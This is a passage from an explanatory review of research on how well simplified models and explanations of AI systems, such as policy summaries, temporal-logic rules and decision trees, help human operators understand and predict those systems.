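| Imitation with race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation with jail and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Fidelity barely differs between the imitations, but trust ranges from 10 to 88 percent. The misleading rules could achieve high fidelity because other facts about a defendant together largely reveal race and gender. The researchers had told participants that the rules showed only correlations, but participants were still misled.

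Each group had only about ten people, and the researchers had set out to mislead them. But a program that looks only for short rules with high fidelity could also produce a misleading explanation by accident, because neither criterion favors the inputs the system actually uses. Such an explanation can affect an operator's predictions as well as their trust. Suppose a vehicle slows down for zebra crossings, and in every test drive the pedestrians cross there. A surrogate with the rule "slows down for pedestrians" would have perfect fidelity in those drives, but it would wrongly predict that the vehicle slows down for someone crossing elsewhere.

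### The case for keeping fidelity scores

Fidelity is still worth measuring despite these results. An operator who relies on a simplified model that often disagrees with the system will often be wrong, whatever the model's other strengths. Fidelity is also quick to measure. A program can compare hundreds of candidate models in the time it takes to recruit one participant, and in the drone study, the researchers used such comparisons to find out which features the trees needed. Finding out whether people benefit from the last few points of fidelity requires experiments that vary it.

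Each of the faults above has a different remedy. Burger recommends keeping the overall score and adding separate checks, and Chlenski and colleagues call agreement on predictions useful for screening.

| Fault | Check |
|---|---|
| Rare actions hardly affect the score | For each action, report how many cases the model predicts and how many of its predictions are right |
| The system nearly always does the same thing | Compare with a reference that always makes the same prediction |
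| Small errors add up | Test forecasts several steps ahead, and run the original system to compare outcomes |
| The test situations differ from the operator's | Score each kind of situation separately, including unfamiliar ones, and leave out impossible inputs |
| The model matches outputs but names the wrong inputs | Change one input at a time and compare how the system and the model respond |
| The scoring method does part of the work | Score with a rule a person could follow, and confirm that random explanations score lower |

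If two inputs always occur together, recorded data cannot show which one affects the system's output, so the tester has to create cases in which only one is present, such as a pedestrian away from any crossing. As another remedy, Lakkaraju and Bastani let six participants ask for different explanations of the bail classifier, such as how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six still trusted the classifier. This result is encouraging, but the method works only if people think of the right question.

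Sampling cannot show what happens in a state that never comes up. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore calculates, for each group of states, the lowest and highest probability with which the agent takes each action within that group. A program can then check that the risk of failure stays below a limit from every possible starting state. This restores some of the certainty of full control but makes the estimates more cautious. Farooq and Iqbal expect that using ranges of probabilities estimated from their simulations would raise their collision figure from 0.3 to about 0.8 percent and make the calculation take two to three times as long.

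Burger advises against combining the checks into one number because how much each check should count depends on the application. The attendant on the bus would give most weight to missed braking, while an engineer looking for the cause of a fault would care more about whether the model identifies the right inputs.

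## How is usefulness tested with people, and how have learned summaries done?

Researchers test whether a simplified model is useful by giving people a task and comparing how well they do with and without the model, or with two different models. The results mean different things for operators depending on the task.

### What an operator needs to know

Human factors researchers often divide an operator's grasp of a situation into three levels of *situation awareness*. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, take these levels from the work of Mica Endsley. In the altitude-capture case, they would be:

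- *Perception*: the pilot sees that the autopilot has left its capture mode.
- *Comprehension*: the pilot understands that it did so because the new altitude is below the point where capture began.
- *Projection*: the pilot expects the aircraft to keep climbing, with no altitude at which it will stop.

An explanation of an AI system can also work at any of these levels, telling the operator what the system is doing (the first), why (the second), or what it will do next or would do if circumstances changed (the third). An operator who only reports a robot's position may need only the first level, but one who has to take over before the robot makes a mistake needs the third. A test that covers only the first level therefore gives little evidence of whether a summary would help the operator who has to take over.

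| What participants do | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the agent's next action | Projection, one step ahead | Whether they could act on the prediction in time |
| Choose the better of two agents | A sound judgement of overall ability | When the better agent fails |
| Match a summary to a video of an agent | The summary distinguishes these agents | Behaviour the agents share |
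| Find what triggers a fault | They can investigate a known problem | Faults nobody is looking for |
| Control or overrule the system | Better outcomes | Misunderstandings that did no harm this time |
| Answer questions while the task is paused | Awareness at each level the questions cover | How they divide their attention when nothing pauses |
| Rate satisfaction or trust | Willingness to use the summary | Whether they have understood it |

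Operators usually want a simplified model to give them better control, but outcomes alone can be misleading. In *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh had 90 online participants decide whether a probe should land on Mars. Only some participants first saw information about satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry. After each participant decided, an AI adviser gave its own decision, and the participant could change theirs.

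Before participants saw the advice, their rate of agreement with the adviser was mostly between 60 and 85 percent of scenarios without the background information, and between 80 and 95 percent with it. After they saw the advice, agreement averaged about 90 percent however much information they had, so measuring only final decisions would have hidden the benefit of the information. The adviser was always right, so participants could reach the correct decision by copying it. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the information would have helped anyone reject bad advice, which is the main reason for keeping a person in charge.

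### Selected moments

Nobody can watch everything an agent does. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, therefore wrote a program that selects short clips of important moments. The importance of a state *s* is

*I*(*s*) = max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*),

the difference between the best and worst actions by the agent's own estimate. For an agent that always takes the action it values most, this is the same as VIPER's weight. The program simulates 50 games and keeps five clips of 40 steps each. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two, so that five nearly identical clips do not fill the summary.

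Amir and Amir tested the clips with three Pac-Man agents. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants recruited online saw summaries of two agents at a time, without the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a bonus for each correct choice. Every participant saw every kind of summary in their experiment.

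| Comparison | Participants | Odds ratio for choosing the better agent |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against the first clips of play | 40 | 12.1 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 40 | 2.4 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips, repeated | 48 | 3.1 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 48 | 5.2 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS, most similar agents only | 48 | 4.2 |

If people chose correctly 60 percent of the time with random clips, an odds ratio of 2.4 would raise this to about 78 percent. The ratio of 12.1 is due as much to the first clips as to HIGHLIGHTS, because the best agent took more risks early in the game and participants who saw only the opening often thought it would soon lose. The advantage over random clips is smaller but appeared in both experiments. In the first, it was significant only for the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did significantly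 better than HIGHLIGHTS only on the most similar pair of agents.

The experiments show that selected clips help people compare agents, which is useful for deciding which one to deploy. They do not show whether people who have watched the clips can predict when the chosen agent will need help. The program may also leave out the moments an operator most needs to see, because a poorly trained agent may not identify a dangerous state as important.

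### How people generalise from examples

Five clips cover a tiny share of the situations an agent can meet, and the viewer has to infer how it would act in the rest. Some programs therefore choose the examples from which a person could best reconstruct the whole policy, which requires an assumption about how people generalise. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) cites Huang and colleagues and Lage and colleagues among the researchers who have worked on this approach.

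Suppose a clip shows a delivery robot taking a long way round a puddle. One viewer may expect the robot to do the same wherever the scene looks similar. This is *imitation learning*, in which a learner copies what was done in the most similar case it has seen. Another viewer may infer that the robot is trying to stay dry, and so expect it to wait indoors when it rains. This is *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a learner works out what the agent wants and uses that to predict what it will do. The first viewer needs clips from many kinds of situation, while the second learns most from a few clips in which the robot has to give something up, such as time, to get what it wants.

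Lage and colleagues compared these two assumptions in 2019. In simulations, the simulated reader reconstructed the policy less accurately when the summary had been chosen for the other way of generalising. People in an experiment generalised differently in different tasks, and choosing examples to match how they generalised could improve their predictions. No single selection method will therefore be best for every audience and task, and a good result in Pac-Man may not carry over to a warehouse.

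### Letting people ask for examples

ASQ-IT lets the user choose which examples to see. The user selects from menus how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between, for example "starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4". The software turns this query into a logical formula, builds a state machine that recognises matching sequences, and searches recordings of the agent for them. The menus for a simulated highway allow 30,000 different queries.

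Amitai and colleagues first checked whether people without training in logic could use the menus. They analysed the answers of 38 online participants, who matched queries to clips and to written descriptions, choosing from four options each time. About 90 percent chose correctly on four of the six questions. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip. No question required participants to understand the agent, so the result applies only to the menus.

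In the second study, thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI tried to find what triggered a fault in a car's driving. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and from then on it tried to hit other cars. Eight students used ASQ-IT, and five could browse 40 clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Each student saw two clips of the fault, proposed a trigger, and then used the assigned tool to check it. The exact trigger earned 3 points, and a partly correct final answer earned 1.

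| Tool | Average score before checking | Average score after checking | Exact final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 1.0 | 1.88 | 4 of 8 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 of 5 |

The ASQ-IT group improved. The other group got worse because three of its five members replaced the correct trigger with a more general one. They could not ask for the clips that would have shown which trigger was correct. One participant said "I need to refute" and that even a hundred more videos would not help.

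This is a plausible advantage of queries, but the groups were too small for a statistical test. If one more person in the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV group had found the exact trigger instead of part of it, that group's final average would have been 1.8, almost the same as the other group's. The groups also started from different scores. The task suited ASQ-IT because its menus could express the trigger exactly. In the first study, users asked for a way to specify the car's speed, which the menus lacked, so a fault that depended on speed would have been much harder to find.

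### Summaries written by a language model

Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, replaced the clips with text. Their program uses fixed rules to describe in words everything an agent observes and does. It then gives the record of 50 runs to GPT-4 Turbo, which writes a summary of how the agent usually behaves. The agents moved around a small grid, with tasks such as finding a key and unlocking a door.

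Six graduate students who train such agents watched about two minutes of video per agent and wrote their own summaries. With partial matches counted as half, the language model's summaries covered 81 percent of the students' points, and the students accepted 82 percent of the model's points. Some of the points they did not accept are probably false, such as the statement that one agent frequently checks for walls, which all three students who assessed that agent rejected. Others may be true, since two minutes of video may not show a habit that appears in 50 runs.

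The researchers then compared the text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips in a study with 192 online participants. Each participant watched a two-minute video of an agent, saw both summaries and rated them. Participants rated the text higher on every measure, and 75.5 percent preferred it. Next, they saw summaries of three agents, either all as text or all as clips, and matched each summary to one of three short videos of agents.

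On this task, neither format was significantly better for any of the three agents (*p*-values from 0.31 to 0.41), and the differences did not all point in the same direction. The results give no evidence that the text summaries surpass the clips, although Admoni and colleagues write in their abstract that the summaries "match or surpass" them. The results also don't establish that the two formats are equally good, because a study of this size could miss a moderate difference. One of the agents acted at random and another could see only nearby squares, so participants may have needed only a rough idea of each agent to tell them apart.

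Several participants praised the text for explaining why the agent acted as it did. However, GPT-4 Turbo had received only a description of the task and a record of the agent's observations, actions and accumulated reward, so any reason in the summary was the model's own interpretation. Unlike viewers of a clip, who know they are interpreting it themselves, readers may mistake the model's interpretation for a fact about the agent.

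### Teams of agents

Several agents acting together are harder to summarise, because each may follow its own policy and know little about what the others are doing. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe a run of such a team as a graph of its tasks. Each node lists one or more tasks and the agents that completed them, and an arrow means one task came before another. If no path connects two tasks, their order is unknown.

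The researchers compared these graphs with abstract policy graphs drawn separately for each agent. In a simulated rescue mission with nine agents and seven tasks, their graph of a single run had 8 nodes, while the policy graphs, which covered everything the agents did in 100 runs, had 534. All 100 runs produced different graphs, so showing every one would take about 800 nodes. The researchers' summary is smaller because it shows a few common runs and leaves out the rest.

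Twenty people recruited through university mailing lists used both methods in random order and answered six questions with each, such as which robots were most likely to complete a task and whether one task always came before another. On average, they got 4.25 right with the new summaries and 3.1 with the policy graphs. The reported statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.7 questions for the difference. To make the new summaries easier to read, Boggess and colleagues had converted them into a table of who did what and a list of rules about order, and showed the three most frequent plans, so the study supports this presentation rather than the 8-node graph.

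In a second study, 21 people predicted robots' behaviour using written answers to questions like "When do robots 2 and 4 do task C?" They did much better with the new answers, which distinguish what must happen first from what may have to happen first, than with the older kind. The difference was 2.2 to 3.0 standard deviations, depending on the type of question. Such large effects are rare and may partly reflect a weak comparison. The older answers listed only certain conditions, and the researchers had produced them by combining answers about individual robots, which could omit what the robots did together.

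### Displays for a robot in a squad

For the US Army Research Laboratory, Boyce and colleagues tested displays for soldiers accompanied by an unmanned vehicle. The displays followed a model with one layer of information for each level of situation awareness. The first layer showed the current state of the vehicle's battery, sensors, mechanics and communications. The second added map zones where the vehicle might face shelling, jamming or difficult ground, and zones where it was safe from them. The third added the vehicle's predicted state at the end of the route and marked which zones were uncertain.

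Forty-five college students, 15 per display, watched the vehicle travel through six simulated missions, which paused for questions. On the four questions compared across all three displays, the groups averaged 78, 78 and 76 percent. A joint test found some difference between the groups (*p* = 0.014), but none of the follow-up comparisons was significant. The second and third displays did not differ on a longer list of questions either (*p* = 0.98).

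The experiment could hardly have shown a benefit from predictions, because the eight questions were about the vehicle's current state, what had changed and why, not what would happen next. When the 15 students with the third display were asked which part of it was useful, 12 named the icons for current status and none named the icons for predicted status, perhaps because they never needed the predictions to answer a question.

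The researchers consider the study a pilot because its groups were small. Encouragingly, the extra information did not measurably increase workload, although students who only watched and answered questions had little else to do.

### Drivers in a real self-driving car

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, tested explanations with professional safety drivers, whose job is to sit in an experimental car and take over if it drives unsafely. Some of the researchers work for Motional, the company behind the car. Their display gives live percentages for a few concepts, such as "close to another vehicle" or "approaching stopped vehicle", that help explain what the car's planning software is doing. It does not summarise the car's whole behaviour.

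In two cases on a private track, the driver was wrong about why the car had stopped, and the display suggested another explanation that the team could test. In the first, the car kept stopping shortly before a passenger pick-up zone, and the driver thought the zone was the reason. The display instead gave a high value for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, the value fell and the car drove on. In the second, the car stopped beside a traffic cone, which the driver thought was the reason, but the display indicated a stopped vehicle that did not exist. The team removed the cone, and the car stopped there again.

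The researchers then showed replays of the track events to nine of Motional's drivers and engineers and to 30 online participants. Each person chose a reason for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do in changed circumstances, first without the explanations and then with them. Beliefs about the reason improved for 8 of the 9 professionals and 27 of the 30 online participants. Switching to the correct reason, becoming more confident in it, or becoming less confident in a wrong one all counted as improvement. No group watched the replay twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second viewing.

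A third study did have a control group. A hundred online participants watched replays from public roads in Las Vegas, which paused for questions about all three levels of awareness. One group saw the concepts and the other saw readings about the car's motion. These are the results for events in which the car's behaviour was surprising:

| Level | Example question | Advantage with concepts, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
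|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What are the inputs to the car? | 1.29 | 0.86 to 1.72 |
| Comprehension | Why is the car doing that? | 1.00 | 0.58 to 1.41 |
| Projection | What would the car do if something changed? | 0.61 | 0.20 to 1.01 |

The advantage is smallest for projection, which matters most to a driver deciding whether to take over. The display nearly gives the answer to the perception question, so the large effect there is less impressive. The concepts made no significant difference for unsurprising events. A person drove the car in the recordings while the planner ran in the background, so nobody in this study had to use a prediction to prevent an accident.

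### Can students and online participants stand in for operators?

Kenny and colleagues found no clear difference between how the professionals' and the online participants' beliefs changed. The online participants tended to start with the same wrong ideas as the safety driver on the track. When a fault is new to everyone, experience may do little to prevent such mistakes, and a large sample of ordinary people can then be a reasonable substitute for professionals. But nine professionals are too few to show that the two groups respond alike.

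Newcomers are less convincing substitutes for operators who have used a system for years. In Javaux's account, pilots forget rare conditions and apply familiar rules where they do not hold. Newcomers have no such habits, so testing them can't show whether a summary would correct those habits. Experience can also make a summary less useful, because operators may already know most of what it contains. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the people responsible for a real Mars landing would have relevant experience, unlike their participants.

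Working conditions also differ from those in the studies. Participants in the Mars study had no time limit, and most participants in the other studies had only one task to do. An operator may have to remember a summary months after reading it, while an alarm is sounding. Motivation differs as well. Amitai and colleagues used graduate students for their fault-finding study partly because online participants want to finish quickly, and people do better at the task when they explore patiently.

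### When ratings and performance disagree

Researchers often collect ratings because they are easy to gather, but ratings are a poor guide to what people have learned. In the second Pac-Man experiment, participants chose the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, yet were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers cannot judge whether a summary is sufficient because they do not know what it leaves out. Participants given the text summaries were significantly more confident about one of the three agents than those who saw clips, but not significantly more accurate.

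Ratings can also understate how much a summary helps. People answered more questions correctly with the new summaries of agent teams than with the older graphs, but rated the new summaries higher on only one of seven measures, completeness, even though they had just learned their scores. Boggess and colleagues think the flowchart style of the older graphs may have been more familiar.

Trust is especially hard to interpret. In the Army study, trust rose over the session only with the second display, from 57.2 to 60.7 on a scale from 11 to 77, and fell slightly with the other two. The pattern was barely significant (*p* = 0.045), and a different trust questionnaire showed no effect. Even a clear increase would not by itself have been an improvement, because nothing in the students' answers suggests that they understood the vehicle better. Boyce and colleagues cite Lee and See's recommendation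 that trust should be appropriate rather than high.

A good explanation can rightly reduce trust. On the Motional test track, the car stopped safely every time it approached a cyclist, but the display showed a probability below 1 percent for "close to cyclist". The driver noticed this and began to switch on self-driving only at lower speeds. The engineers later discovered that the planner received no information about cyclists and had been choosing paths that would have hit them; a separate emergency system had stopped the car.

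## Does a more faithful model help people more?

An exactly correct description contains no errors that could mislead an operator, but the operator still has to work out what follows from it, which can be hard. In two experiments at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, people read rules that stated exactly which movements a robot was allowed to make, and judged whether the robot was certain to win a simple game. They were right 45 percent of the time in the first experiment and 65 percent in the second.

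### Exact rules for a robot

The rules were in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time. The symbol G, for "globally", means that a condition holds at every moment of an interval. F, for "finally", means that it holds at some moment of the interval. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, give an example from earlier research that combines three conditions:

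| Condition | Formula | Plain translation |
|---|---|---|
| A | G[470, 491] (z < 1.69) | *z* stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491 |
| B | G[473, 490] (v ≥ 3.31) | *v* stays at 3.31 or above from time 473 to 490 |
| C | F[473, 491] (y < 10.54) | *y* is below 10.54 at least once from time 473 to 491 |

The complete rule, "(A and B) or (not A and C)", can be satisfied in two ways. Within the stated times, either *z* stays below 1.69 and *v* stays at or above 3.31, or *z* reaches 1.69 at least once and *y* is below 10.54 at least once.

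Researchers often describe rules written in temporal logic as easy for people to interpret. Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim. Three cited social science research in support, but none built that research into its method, and none tested whether anyone other than its authors could interpret the rules.

Their own experiment had 62 participants and used a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 combinations of a starting position and a rule, and chose one of three answers: every plan that follows the rule wins, some plan that follows the rule loses, or no plan can follow the rule. The rule appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but the format did not significantly affect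 their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty.

Participants averaged 45 percent. Random guessing would have scored 33 percent, but approving every rule would have scored about 50 percent, because half of the rules guaranteed a win. Participants leaned towards approval, and were usually right about rules that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss.

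As a simpler example, suppose a robot has to reach a goal within 30 steps without ever coming next to a red player, and its rule is "reach the goal within 30 steps, and stay away from red players for the first 20". People can easily imagine a robot following this rule and winning, but the rule also allows it to pass right beside a red player at step 25. A rule is unsafe if it allows even one losing plan, and Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they had found a winning one.

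Thirteen participants were familiar with formal methods. Greater familiarity correlated only weakly with higher scores (0.28). These thirteen were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. An operator who was as confident when wrong would approve unsafe rules and see no reason to ask for a second opinion.

### Practice with examples

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. The study used the game from the simpler example above, and participants could now answer only valid or invalid. One group had to draw three winning paths that followed a rule before calling it valid, or one losing path that followed it before calling it invalid. A second group did the same, but software also told them whether each path followed the rule. A control group answered without drawing paths.

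The control group averaged 62 percent, the group that drew paths without feedback 66 percent, and the group that drew them with feedback 67 percent. The differences were not significant, but drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. Without feedback, 34 percent of the paths broke the rule they were meant to follow. Even correct paths could be misleading, because a person can draw three valid winning paths and never think of the losing one. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught.

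The two averages are not directly comparable:

| | 2023 experiment | 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 62 | About 43 of 55 |
| Judgements per person | 30 | 10 |
| Answers to choose from | 3 | 2 |
| Score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Symbols in each rule | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| Average score | 45% | 65% |

People scored 12 points above guessing in the first experiment and 15 points above it in the second, so the rise in scores from 45 to 65 percent does not show that they understood the second set of rules much better. The second analysis also left out eight people who had given up and four who had thought aloud while taking part. The bias towards approval was not significant in the second experiment.

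Neither experiment tested very short rules, gave people more than one session to learn, or gave them software that searches for a losing plan. A model checker could do that search when the game and the winning condition are written formally. Hurley and colleagues suggest automatically showing people borderline cases. The task was also unusually demanding, because participants had to consider every plan a rule allowed. Participants did better in an earlier study that Siu and colleagues reanalysed, in which students and researchers who knew temporal logic only had to check whether one sequence of events satisfied a rule.

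The experiments therefore show that an exact description can be too hard to use, even when it is written in plain English. They did not test whether a less exact description would have worked better.

### Soundness and completeness

An explanation of a system can contain false statements, or it can leave things out. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, varied the two separately. They use *soundness* for the extent to which what an explanation says is true of the system, and *completeness* for the extent to which it covers the system.

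Researchers built a music recommender that worked in two stages. It first found listeners with similar tastes and took artists from their playlists. It then chose songs by those artists by combining the votes of 100 decision trees, which used features such as tempo and loudness. Seventeen people without a background in computer science each received up to eight recommendations, with explanations on paper.

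| Group | Explanation of each song | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | A sample of the real trees | 15 | Yes |
| Medium on both | One tree that imitates the 100 | 10 | No |
| High soundness, low completeness | A sample of the real trees | 5 | No |
| Low soundness, high completeness | One feature that best imitates the 100 | 15 | Yes |

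The single tree and the single feature are surrogates, so this directly tests what happens when a surrogate gets simpler and less faithful. The researchers counted each person's correct statements about the recommender, subtracted the incorrect ones, and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

Three of the four highest scores came from the group with high soundness and high completeness. Most of the medium group were among the lowest scorers, although the researchers had expected them to do best and had expected the fuller material to overwhelm people. People who got the real trees without the overview also did badly. They saw the most accurate account of how each song was chosen, but had more unanswered questions and often missed how the recommender chose artists.

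Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness, but their design supports a narrower conclusion. Of the two groups with high completeness, the one given the true explanation did better, so soundness seems to have helped people who could see the whole process. No group had both low soundness and low completeness, so the study cannot show whether soundness helps people who see only part of the process.

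The less sound explanations also reduced trust. The three lowest trust ratings came from people who had seen only one feature per song. One of them complained that the explanation was always about loudness and never about energy or anything else. These participants were right that something was missing, although nobody had told them the explanation was a simplification. They still thought learning about the recommender was well worth the effort, more so than the two groups with less complete explanations did.

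All these results come from groups of four or five people, and the researchers ran no significance tests. The score also somewhat favours longer explanations, because people who have read more true statements have more to repeat. It measures what people believed about the recommender, and the study did not test whether they could use those beliefs to correct its choices.

Leaving things out also led every participant to assume, at some point, that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though all of them had a full list of its inputs. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, address this kind of mistake, in which people infer something false that the explanation never stated. They propose giving people pairs of explanations, each of which makes up for what the other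 leaves open. An operator may thus form a false belief because of what a simplified model leaves out, even if everything it states is true.

### Which kind of fidelity suits which task?

In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) varied the fidelity of explanations across several tasks. Each explanation gave every input a weight, and a positive weight meant that a higher value of that input raises the system's output. To measure fidelity, they multiplied each input by its weight, added the results, and compared the total with the system's actual output for cases close to the one being explained.

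They also measured two other properties. An explanation is *sparse* if most of its weights are zero, which makes it short. It is *robust* if it hardly changes from one case to a similar one. If *w* and *w*′ are the explanations for two inputs *x* and *x*′, the researchers calculate

|*w* − *w*′| / |*x* − *x*′|

for all pairs of inputs within a set distance, and take the largest value. A robust explanation has a low value. They then prepared four kinds of explanation. One was as faithful as possible. The others were sparse, robust, or both, and as faithful as that restriction allowed.

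Participants played doctors treating extraterrestrials so that they could not rely on medical knowledge. Advice from an "alien researcher" contained the explanation. After practicing on ten cases with answers, participants judged 30 new ones.

| Task | Result for all participants | Result for the better-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a diagnosis used a forbidden trait | Most faithful beat the other three | The same |
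| Decide whether a risk score goes up or down after one measurement changes | Robust beat sparse | Robust beat sparse and most faithful |
| Predict whether an alien is healthy or sick | Most faithful beat sparse-and-robust | Most faithful also beat robust |
| Make the same prediction under time pressure | No significant differences | Sparse beat most faithful |

Fidelity matters most in the first task because the forbidden trait often had a small effect, and a shorter explanation could give it a weight of zero. One participant noticed that the advice gave the trait a weight of zero even in practice cases where the doctor had used it, and did not know whether to rely on the advice.

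In the second task, the most faithful explanation did worse than a less faithful one. The risk score followed a general trend with small waves on top. Suppose it rises with temperature overall but dips slightly between 20 and 21 degrees. At 20 degrees, the most faithful explanation gives temperature a negative weight, because that is correct for nearby temperatures. A person asked about 30 degrees would then predict that the risk falls, when it rises. The robust explanation misses the dip, but it gives temperature a positive weight everywhere, which matches the overall trend.

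The robust explanation was less faithful only when fidelity was measured on nearby inputs. On changes as large as those in the task, it would have been the more faithful of the two. The result therefore shows that a designer should measure fidelity over the changes the operator will ask about, not that people benefit from false explanations.

Some participants with robust explanations also did well on this task by working out rules from the practice cases instead of using the explanations. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that an explanation that never changed was easy to ignore, which left people free to study the measurements. If so, part of the advantage of robust explanations came from participants ignoring them.

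These findings are less certain than they may appear in the table. The researchers recruited 287 people but analysed only the 156 who passed comprehension checks, a median of ten participants per explanation and task. They had first simulated users with simple decision trees that learned each task from ten examples, then chose the settings in which the simulation showed clear differences. Of the 17 differences it predicted, 7 appeared among all participants and 13 among the better-scoring half. But that half was selected by the outcome under study and had only about five people in each condition. Still, no significant result contradicted the simulation, and the advantage of faithful explanations for finding a forbidden trait appeared in the whole sample.

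### The same policy in different formats

Two explanations can be equally faithful and still differ in usefulness. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) presented one decision tree that controlled a simulated car on a three-lane highway in four formats: a tree, text from a template, simplified text with indentation, and a computer program. They recruited 231 people online. Each person watched four short clips and predicted what the car would do next, first without the explanation and then with it.

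To take confidence into account, the researchers calculated

score = Σ *c*after δafter − Σ *c*before δbefore,

where δ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, *c* is the person's confidence on a scale from 0.2 to 1, and each sum is over the four clips. If someone was wrong and extremely confident before the explanation, and right and moderately confident (0.6) after it, that clip adds 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 to the score.

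People got more of the four predictions right with the tree than with either kind of text, by an estimated margin of more than one prediction. Yet people rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree or the program. Fidelity cannot explain these differences, because all four formats came from the same tree.

The best format also depended on the reader. People with little experience of computer science did relatively better with the simplified text, and only 46 of the 231 participants reported any such experience. One participant found the program "functionally useless". Preferences also differ between studies. In *Why?* (2021), all ten participants preferred visual explanations of an agent to text, and several said the text took too much mental effort. If an organisation lets its operators vote on a format, they may choose one they like but cannot use.

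### When reading the model takes time

In the highway study, people had nothing else to do while they read. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) compared people who only watched a robot with people who worked alongside it. The robot, a character in the building game Minecraft, followed two small decision trees, each with four possible outcomes. It used one to guess what the human was doing and the other to choose its next action.

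In the first study, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each of three displays: no explanation, a short status line with the result of the robot's decision, or the full trees with the active branches highlighted. The game stopped every two minutes so that they could answer questions. Both explanations helped people understand what the robot was doing, but only the trees significantly improved their predictions of what it would do next. Both were accurate, so the trees' advantage came from showing more of the policy.

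In the second study, 30 other people built an 89-part house with the robot as quickly as they could. The robot could gather and craft materials, but only the human could build. The researchers divided participants into 17 experts and 13 novices by how quickly they had built the house alone.

Novices finished significantly faster with the status line than with no explanation or with the full trees. Although the full trees had helped people predict the robot while watching it, they gave novices no significant advantage over having no explanation when finishing the job. Experts were significantly slower with an explanation than without one, and faster when the display showed one level of the robot's policy than when it showed both.

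Paleja and colleagues think that experts already had a good idea of what a cooperative robot would do, so the effort of reading the display outweighed the benefit. The result could be different with a robot that behaves unexpectedly. "Expert" means someone who is good at Minecraft, and none of the participants knew this robot well. The researchers also chose the two groups only after seeing the building times. Participants still rated the robot as more intelligent when it came with the full trees, although it was the same robot.

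An operator could avoid some of this burden by opening the details only when needed. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, an experiment from 2026, tested this with explanations of an AI system's training data. Detailed explanations shown all at once did not consistently help people criticise the data better than summaries did. People who could reveal the details step by step took in much more, and reported about as much mental effort as people who read summaries. People still found summaries more comfortable. The experiment concerned training data, so it is only indirect evidence about an operator who has to watch a machine while reading.

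### A model the operator can change

In the Minecraft study, people could read the robot's policy but not change it. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) let some people rewrite their AI teammate's policy. Fifty participants, ten per group, played the cooking game Overcooked with the AI, four rounds in each of two kitchens. In one kitchen, a barrier forced the players to pass items to each other. In the other, cooperation was optional but could earn more points.

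| Group | Teammate | Between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decision tree | The person sees the tree and can edit it |
| 2 | Decision tree | The teammate trains for five minutes, and the person sees the new tree |
| 3 | Decision tree | The person sees the tree |
| 4 | The same tree as in group 3 | The person sees nothing |
| 5 | Neural network | The person sees nothing |

Groups 3 and 4 give the cleanest comparison, because they played with the same teammate and only one group could see the tree it followed. Seeing the tree gave no measurable advantage in points. The tree was perfectly faithful because it was the teammate's actual policy. It was also tiny, with two or three outcomes depending on the kitchen, so people may have been able to learn what the teammate did just by playing.

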